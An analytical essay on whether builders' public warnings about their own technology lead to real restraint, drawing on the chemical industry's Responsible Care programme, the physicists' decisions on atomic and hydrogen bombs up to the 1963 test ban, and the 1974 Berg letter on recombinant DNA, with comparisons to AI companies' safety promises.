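The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing incompatible demands can meet some with talk, others with formal decisions, and the rest with action. If the public wants caution and investors want speed, a company can talk about caution and build quickly. Brunsson called this *organised hypocrisy*: talk in one direction compensates for action in the other. On this view, a company has more need to talk about danger when it is speeding up, so stronger warnings would accompany less restraint.

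Psychologists have proposed a similar effect in individuals, called *moral licensing*, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001 that students who had been given the chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. A researcher who has just signed an open letter might likewise feel free to get back to work. But later studies have weakened the evidence for moral licensing. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2015 and found a fairly small average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, and their own three earlier attempts to repeat a well-known experiment had found no effect. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for publication bias in 2019, the estimate fell to between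 zero and about 0.18, which is too small to support a claim about how the heads of AI companies behave.

Companies may also act voluntarily to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that the public must use resources to organise and campaign. In an invented example, a strict law is worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it uses resources worth 4, a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily do enough to give the public 7, the law would add only 3. That is less than the 4 needed to campaign, so the public doesn't campaign and no law passes. The companies avoid the law's stricter requirements, and the public gets 7 instead of 6.

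In this model, the companies make a real effort because they fear a law. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by the membership of conservation groups. The public is at risk when it can't see how much effort the companies make. If the companies in the example announce 7 and deliver 1, and the public believes them, the public ends up 5 worse off than it would have been with the law. The companies would also have little reason to keep up even genuine efforts once the threat of a law had passed.

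In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The fault lay in the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found a ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, though the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the problem, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and flew again. When the shuttle returned, they came to expect damaged rings, and a slightly worse one alarmed them only as far as it differed from the last. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*. She found that the engineers had recorded and discussed the danger all along, mostly following the rules, so people can evidently get used to a danger even while they are talking about it.

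Repeated survival reassures people more than it should. Suppose somebody thinks each release of a new AI model carries either a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, and considers the two equally likely. Ten releases would pass without disaster 90 per cent of the time if the higher figure is right and 99 per cent if the lower one is. After ten releases without disaster, the person should lower their estimate of the chance that the higher figure is right only from 50 per cent to 48 per cent.

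### Responsible Care

Most of these mechanisms are hard to measure. The American chemical industry provides an unusually good test, because its leading companies made a joint promise and federal law required them to report what their plants released.

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, started a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

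The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes did not specify how much a company should reduce its pollution. They required "ongoing reduction", which a company could pursue by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

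King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what each plant should emit given its size and line of business, and scored it on the difference between its actual and estimated emissions. They compared the members with the rest of the industry. Only 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

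Companies that joined tended to be bigger, better known and more polluting than others in the same line of business. Once in the programme, they improved more slowly than companies outside it. This last result is uncertain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, a method that relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully to begin with. King and Lenox were more confident that members did not improve faster than non-members.

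The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. The acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme. Someone who looked only at the industry totals might have credited the programme with speeding up its members' improvement. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members, in which case it would have affected companies that had not made the promise.

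The chemical companies' shared promise may have been too weak to change their behavior because pollution mostly damages the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by working on public opinion without reducing pollution. Fishermen who take too many fish, by contrast, soon run out of fish. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failure also falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. An AI company that believes its own warnings about extinction is partly in the fishermen's position, because it would share the disaster. For smaller harms, such as fraud by someone using its model, it is closer to the chemical companies.

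In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that this study could not settle the matter, because companies choose whether to join and those that do may differ in ways that also affect their pollution. Some of the data were also poor (a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80). So they looked for pressures that pushed a company into the programme without affecting the plant they were measuring. For example, if local politics at a New Jersey plant led Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana would join too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. The method works only if what Dow learned in New Jersey did not help it clean up in Louisiana.

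In their 2013 paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. In an earlier draft, they had found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is uncertain, but they did not find that joining reduced pollution on average in either the draft or the published paper.

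The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. They estimated that taking part in Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction, though a second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The most likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. Companies had their own reasons to follow the safety advice they got from the programme's meetings and codes. If AI companies are similar, shared safety practices should spread well where they protect the company's own business and poorly where they mainly protect everyone else.

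### Outside inspectors

In 2002 The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported that the industry answered such criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, also required every member to have independent auditors certify its management system. Critics had long said that the industry's programme lacked outside checks, so this requirement was close to what they had asked for.

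Third-party certification seems to have changed very little. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado drafted *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* in 2013. The version published in 2019 followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how members' emissions changed after certification with the change at other chemical plants. It found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies may have missed a small benefit, but their results suggest that certification did not transform the programme.

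The auditors' instructions may explain this. According to Vidovic and colleagues, a company had to show that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals and that it was making progress. Nobody set emission levels that it had to reach. An AI company could pass a similar audit by showing that it has a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, even if the procedure always ends in a release.

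Who employs the auditor also matters. In *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked part of their work. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Unlike the American certifiers, the Gujarat auditors measured emissions against a legal limit.

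King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute showed the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also few and faced less competition than chemical companies, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success.

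The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that did so did go on to comply better with the law and perform better environmentally. Regulators inspected them less, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. But a 2008 version of the study found clear benefits only at plants that already had good records. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* adds that watching such companies works better than warning them.

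These companies had told a regulator about a specific offence, which is riskier than adopting a general principle because it draws attention to the company. Joining Responsible Care, by contrast, gave a heavy polluter some cover. The good records suggest that self-reporting partly selects for companies that were already careful, so it may be better at identifying them than at reforming the rest.

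### Signs that tell the two apart

A company that has just issued a warning and is still building fits either account. Its actions over the next few years should show which fits better, and four things are worth watching.

One sign is whether a company's promises become more or less specific. If its words are starting to bind it, the company will state what it will do, at what point and by when, because critics and staff keep asking. If the words are a substitute for action, it will tend to replace numbers with phrases like "appropriate safeguards". Length is a poor guide, as the 100 practices of Responsible Care show. A better test is whether any sentence could turn out to be false. Companies sometimes have honest reasons to loosen a promise, for instance if a test they relied on proves useless, but they should then be able to say what the new version still forbids.

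Outsiders also need to be able to check the promises. Judging by the evidence from Gujarat and Responsible Care, it matters who picks and pays the inspectors, and whether they examine results or paperwork. King and Lenox could do their study only because a law had forced thousands of plants to publish their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

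A company shows most clearly whether it is committed to a promise the first time keeping it requires a significant sacrifice. The company can avoid this test by rewriting the promise beforehand, or by deciding that its triggering condition has not been met. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability is therefore much more credible if somebody outside the company decides when a model has reached that level. AI companies have begun to face this test with their written safety promises.

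Finally, a company's attitude to binding rules can be judged by the position it takes on a particular bill, as with California's SB 1047. A builder that wants to be careful but fears losing to rivals should welcome a law that binds them all, whereas one using voluntary measures to prevent a law will argue that those measures make it unnecessary. Responsible Care began partly in anticipation of stricter regulation, according to Vidovic and colleagues, and if it was meant to prevent that, it failed. The law covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Perhaps lawmakers learned from the programme what they could reasonably demand, or perhaps they acted because it had disappointed them. The association's lobbying over those 14 years would be better evidence of what it wanted than the codes it wrote.

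## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1963

The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons left good records of what they feared and what they did about it. Many of the same people took part in four decisions: to start work on an atomic bomb in 1939, to continue after the German threat had gone, to seek international control in 1946, and to oppose the hydrogen bomb in 1949. They gave most of their advice in secret, so the public could not hold anyone to it until years later.

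### Fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin by bombarding them with neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933 and now worked in New York, saw that if each splitting atom released two or more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was studying the same question in Paris, and suggested that physicists keep such results out of the journals. Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi held back their own papers. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway in March, and followed in April with an estimate of the number of neutrons released. That month the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives.

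For a few weeks this was real restraint, a delay at step 4 of the six-step scale, because the physicists wanted to publish and held off out of fear. It ended because a single laboratory disagreed. American journals did stop printing work on fission in 1940, but a Soviet physicist noticed the absence of papers. According to a review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he guessed that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. The letter may not have mattered much, since Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible.

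In the summer of 1939 Szilard changed his approach and drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Albert Einstein signed the letter on 2 August. The builders' first warning to their government was therefore a reason to build. Roosevelt set up a committee with an initial $6,000, and the large effort that became the Manhattan Project followed two years later.

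The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Germans had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, was working in Germany. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans concluded at the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built anything like the Manhattan Project's factories. In the race model, teams take more care when they know nothing about their rivals, but the Allied physicists assumed the worst about Germany and hurried.

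### When the German threat disappeared

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that Manhattan Project scientists helped to found, British atomic scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem not to have argued this very forcefully, and the Americans did not accept what they did say.

American intelligence was looking for its own answer. According to Houghton, a historian of the search, officials in Washington asked their man in Switzerland that autumn to locate 33 scientists, 30 of them German. In the spring of 1944, the Swiss physicist Paul Scherrer reported that the Germans were moving laboratories into the countryside to escape bombing. Anyone already worried could take this as a sign that the work was important. The Alsos Mission, a team sent to Italy to question physicists, waited for months because the Allied armies could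 not reach Rome.

In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, concluded that Germany "had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" soon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted this by about the start of December. Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working, according to his biographer Stan Norris in a comment on a blog post by Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*.

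Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, sailed home on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat had joined to stop Hitler from using such a weapon unopposed, and when he heard that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of the file was invented, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going, so he could not put his argument to the people who stayed.

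Rotblat's motives were probably more mixed than his famous account, first published in 1985, suggests. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, believes the British partly pushed him out. Groves disliked having foreigners on the British team who might carry secrets around Europe after the war, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. His wife was also trapped in Poland. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) describes papers that contradict parts of his account. Still, he is the only scientist known to have walked out, and by his own account he asked to leave within days of hearing about the Germans.

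Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Some wanted to end the war with Japan quickly to save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He writes that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

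Later testimony from people who stayed suggests that many of them never reconsidered whether to keep working on the bomb. In Polenberg's transcript of the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that he and his colleagues began "thinking about the moral implications" only after the bomb had fallen on Japan. Richard Feynman said in a 1981 television interview that he had joined because of Germany, and that it did not occur to him to reconsider when Germany surrendered. Robert Wilson, who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's effect on civilisation, later wished he had left when Germany surrendered, but said that the idea of leaving was not in the air.

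Nobody had settled in advance what would count as a reason to stop. Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, describes the goal as shifting gradually from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for first use against Japan. Work did not slow in the winter of 1944, as it should have if fear of Germany had kept the project going. The scientists found new reasons for work already under way. One, which Oppenheimer shared, was that only using the bomb on Japan would frighten the world enough to prevent a later nuclear war.

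### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Most of the people who did reconsider worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had largely finished its main wartime job. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff on the government's plans on 2 June 1945, and a committee under the physicist James Franck then wrote a report for the secretary of war. Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg were on the committee.

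Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that other countries already knew the basic science. They expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report. They argued that a larger American stockpile would give little protection, because American industry was concentrated in a few cities and an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

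The committee therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan. If governments could agree to control the bomb, such an attack would destroy the trust they needed. The committee preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, after which America could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If no agreement was possible, keeping the bomb secret for longer was still better, because an early explosion would start the arms race before America had built up its lead. The committee conceded that delay might backfire if Congress would not pay for further work without seeing a result.

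Franck and his colleagues knew that their position looked odd, since scientists had started the project. They explained that fear of Germany had been the "compelling reason" for working so fast. An army censor later blotted out the next sentence of their report. They wanted restraint in using the bomb but did not ask anyone to stop making it. Their case for delay even assumed that America would use the time to build more.

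The government also asked other builders, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who made up the Science Panel advising the Interim Committee on atomic policy. They replied in mid-June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and said they had no special competence in political or military questions. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice to use the bomb.

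Szilard had already tried to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed, according to La radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. On 17 July he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, only 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The largest group, 46 per cent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan and then another chance to surrender. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August, while Truman was abroad, and there is no sign that the president saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

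Both documents belong at step 1 (words only), and hardly anyone could read them. The government released a censored version of the Franck Report in early 1946.

### The plans for international control

After the war the scientists' ideas got much further. In March 1946 a group led by David Lilienthal, which included Oppenheimer, wrote a plan for the State Department official Dean Acheson. The plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Any country found mining uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it intended. America would release its knowledge in stages and keep its bombs until the system was running.

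Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no country should be able to veto punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban and destroy atomic bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The Americans would not give up their bombs until inspection worked, and the Soviets would not admit inspectors while only America had bombs. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

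The plans arose from fear of an arms race, which had already begun. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, so he might well have refused any plan that involved inspectors. But the Americans did not try very hard to find one he might accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported that scientists at the Brookhaven laboratory were still complaining that their government presented its proposals "on a take-it-or-leave-it basis". The plans called for a binding rule, which would have been step 6, but they remained at step 1.

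### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which people then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to heat and squeeze forms of hydrogen until their atoms fuse. Its makers can add fuel almost without limit. In September 1949, American instruments detected the first Soviet atomic test, and several powerful people wanted the Super in response. On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump". The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon lobbied for the Super too.

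The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October, and none of them supported one. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though nobody could be sure a design would work without testing it. A bomb light enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles, and one delivered by ship could be larger still.

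Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in a majority annex that the Super "should never be produced" and might become a "weapon of genocide". They answered the race argument by saying that building the Super would not stop the Russians from building one, and that America's many atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Russians used theirs. They also argued that America could set an example by holding back.

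In a minority annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but they linked American restraint to a proposal that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other governments would probably detect a test even without inspectors. Fermi told Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that he had wanted to outlaw the bomb "before it was born".

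If the government had followed the majority, the result would have been a narrow halt at step 5. In the same report, the advisers asked for more uranium, better atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on using a little fusion to boost ordinary atomic bombs. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, stresses in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Super was the only nuclear weapon they opposed.

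Lilienthal, by then the commission's chairman, sided with the advisers, and three of the five commissioners opposed the crash programme. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what happened next in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Acheson, now secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why an American example of restraint would influence Stalin, and Bundy found that neither man ever gave a solid reason. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers for seven minutes. When he asked, "Can the Russians do it?", they nodded, and he said there was no choice.

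The advisers had lost without a public argument. A senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, and for nearly three weeks nobody noticed. The committee kept its report secret, as its instructions required, and Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side. Oppenheimer and Conant stayed on as advisers, but four years later the government used Oppenheimer's opposition against him. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he said the committee had never meant its opposition to be permanent, then conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme.

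### Hans Bethe's return

In the autumn of 1949, Bethe turned down Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb. In February 1950, he and eleven other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to be the first to use one. That summer, after the Korean War broke out, he began helping with the bomb. He later said he had hoped to show that it was impossible. Fermi also spent part of the summer on calculations for the bomb.

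In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design for the hydrogen bomb that looked certain to work. Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet." Bethe spent much of 1952 working on the bomb at Los Alamos. He later explained that somebody else would have done the job if he hadn't, and that he might be a force for disarmament if he was there. He added that he sometimes wished he had been a more consistent idealist.

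Part of his reasoning had some merit. In 1949 nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb could work, so it was reasonable to hope that nobody would ever have one. Once Americans had found a design, Soviet physicists could presumably find it too. But the moral objection in the two annexes was as strong as before, and a Soviet bomb would not have removed it. Bethe had also suggested building a very large ordinary atomic bomb instead. York records that the government took up this idea as a backup for the hydrogen bomb, not a substitute.

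### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb by the time Truman decided. Andrei Sakharov, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, joined a hydrogen bomb group in 1948 and within months proposed the "layer cake", a bomb with alternating layers of heavy and light fuel, according to sakharov.space. He described an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable", and the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes his remark that he and Teller were practically mirror images. In his memoirs he also admits that he built "an illusory world to justify myself".

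Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and pressed on either way. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) notes that he rejected the Fermi–Rabi proposal for the same agreement. Holloway's research in Soviet sources supports this view, and a reviewer in The Independent concluded from it that the idea of stopping the race through American restraint was hollow.

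Truman's order does, however, seem to have hurried the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, which was already under way. Documents published in *The Race Accelerates*, by the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, show that within four days of the order, the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb discussed speeding up work on the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton bomb of the layer cake design, with a trial in 1952 and a finished weapon in 1954. A megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT, roughly seventy times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

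York did not assume that the Soviets would have copied American restraint. He asked what it would have cost if they had not. His argument depends on the order of the tests:

| Date | Country | Test | Force | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb design, but not a usable weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 megatons | Very large atomic bomb |
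| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer cake | 0.4 megatons | Atomic bomb with some fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry once adapted |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | Over 1 megaton | First Soviet true hydrogen bomb |

If America had held back and the Soviets had tested everything on the dates they actually did, the layer cake would have been no more powerful than King, so it would not have given the Soviets an advantage. It would have alarmed the Americans into a crash programme in August 1953, with faster computers and three more years of basic research to draw on. York thought they would have had a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, within months of the Soviet one. The gap would hardly have mattered, since it takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal.

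York called that the worst plausible case. He thought it more likely that the Soviets, with no American explosion to show that a better design existed, would have taken until 1957 or 1958. The best outcome, in which neither country built the weapon, had much less than an even chance, but York thought it valuable enough to justify a small risk.

Goncharov's account, published two decades later, supports York's guess about delay. In January 1954 Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich were still planning to squeeze the fusion fuel with hot gas from an atomic explosion, and the theorists doubted that it would work. News of Bravo then convinced them that the Americans had an effective design, and in March and April they realised that they could use the explosion's radiation instead. But they had begun looking for a two-stage bomb before Mike, and might have got there anyway. They had also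 tried to learn from Mike's fallout by collecting fresh snow, but failed because, as Sakharov recalled, a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought that no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had got the weapon first after America renounced it. He believed that Truman was right on the choice put to him. But nobody had offered Truman the Fermi–Rabi option, which could have become a ban on testing hydrogen bombs with a little work. Such a ban would have required no inspectors on Soviet soil, and the means of checking it had just detected the Soviet atomic test. Holloway (1996) credits Strauss, the Super's first official champion, with starting the urgent effort behind that detection. Oppenheimer understood the idea, but he told the diplomat George Kennan that any plan looser than the existing American proposals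 would cause too much dissent to be ready in time.

The evidence suggests that Stalin would not have matched American restraint, but that restraint would have done America little harm and would probably have delayed the Soviet weapon. Stalin died in March 1953, and York thought his successors and President Eisenhower were more interested in arms control. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, but he could also have asked how long America could safely wait to see whether they did.

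### What produced the 1963 test ban

Bravo was much more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The boat's 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. This gave people far from any battlefield reason to fear the tests themselves.

Scientists had also begun to speak in public. Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a manifesto in 1955 warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and Rotblat also signed it. In 1957 he helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

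The test of 22 November 1955 led Sakharov to confront the danger of the weapons he was building. *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) recounts that it followed an abortive attempt two days earlier. The blast killed a soldier and a two-year-old girl. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast to the hope that such bombs would explode only over test sites. The marshal in charge replied with a crude joke implying that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. Sakharov later estimated that fallout would eventually kill thousands of people for every megaton exploded. In 1961 he asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to stay out of politics. Sakharov then helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviets exploded that October, the largest ever.

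Khrushchev was ending a pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all observed since late 1958. This delay at step 4 lasted nearly three years without a treaty. The three governments had tried to turn it into a complete ban but could not agree on underground tests, which are hard to tell from small earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would allow three.

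In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because they were harder to detect. Better detection can't explain the treaty's timing, because the Americans had been able to detect an atmospheric test since 1949.

Public alarm about fallout explains why governments wanted to move nuclear tests out of the air, but it had been strong for years before they agreed to do so in 1963. Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made similar offers in September 1961 and August 1962. Khrushchev refused each time. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and the following July he accepted. The timing suggests that the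 crisis mattered a great deal, although Khrushchev had also fallen out with China and had his own reasons to improve relations with Washington.

The scientists' contribution is harder to isolate. Pauling, Rotblat and others helped to make fallout a public issue. Without public concern about it, there might have been no offer for Khrushchev to accept. Sakharov believed he had also helped from inside. In 1962 he urged the minister in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons to revive the idea of a ban that left out underground tests. The evidence doesn't show how much difference either effort made.

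The Partial Test Ban Treaty belongs at step 6 because a weapons laboratory could no longer decide on its own to test in the air. However, no court could punish a government that broke the treaty, and any party could withdraw at three months' notice. The treaty restricted the builders much less than Fermi and Rabi had proposed. France and China did not join. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, though nearly all the later tests were underground. Governments had agreed to limit fallout nearly fourteen years after Oppenheimer's committee advised against the hydrogen bomb, but both countries kept building hydrogen bombs.

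## Genetic engineering, dangerous viruses and mirror life

Biologists have a better record of stopping than the nuclear physicists. Several times since 1974, people leading a line of research have publicly warned that it might be dangerous, then postponed or abandoned it. What they gave up varied widely, and some resumed within about a year.

### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow out of control, and some biologists thought it might cause cancer in people. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course that June, and Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar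 Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). He then talked it over with friends and colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later. He carried on with a related one, which contributed to his Nobel Prize in 1980.

His decision did not stop anyone else. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to make *recombinant DNA*, which combines DNA from different organisms. Other laboratories began asking for the plasmids (small loops of DNA) used in the method. TIME's *Doomsday* reports that some wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. He tried to get everyone to stop together rather than going ahead himself.

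He was well placed to try, because scientists at a conference in 1973 had voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy had put Berg in charge of a committee. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in the journal Science on 26 July 1974, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution in linking other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

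Berg's committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that complying would mean postponing, or possibly abandoning, some worthwhile experiments.

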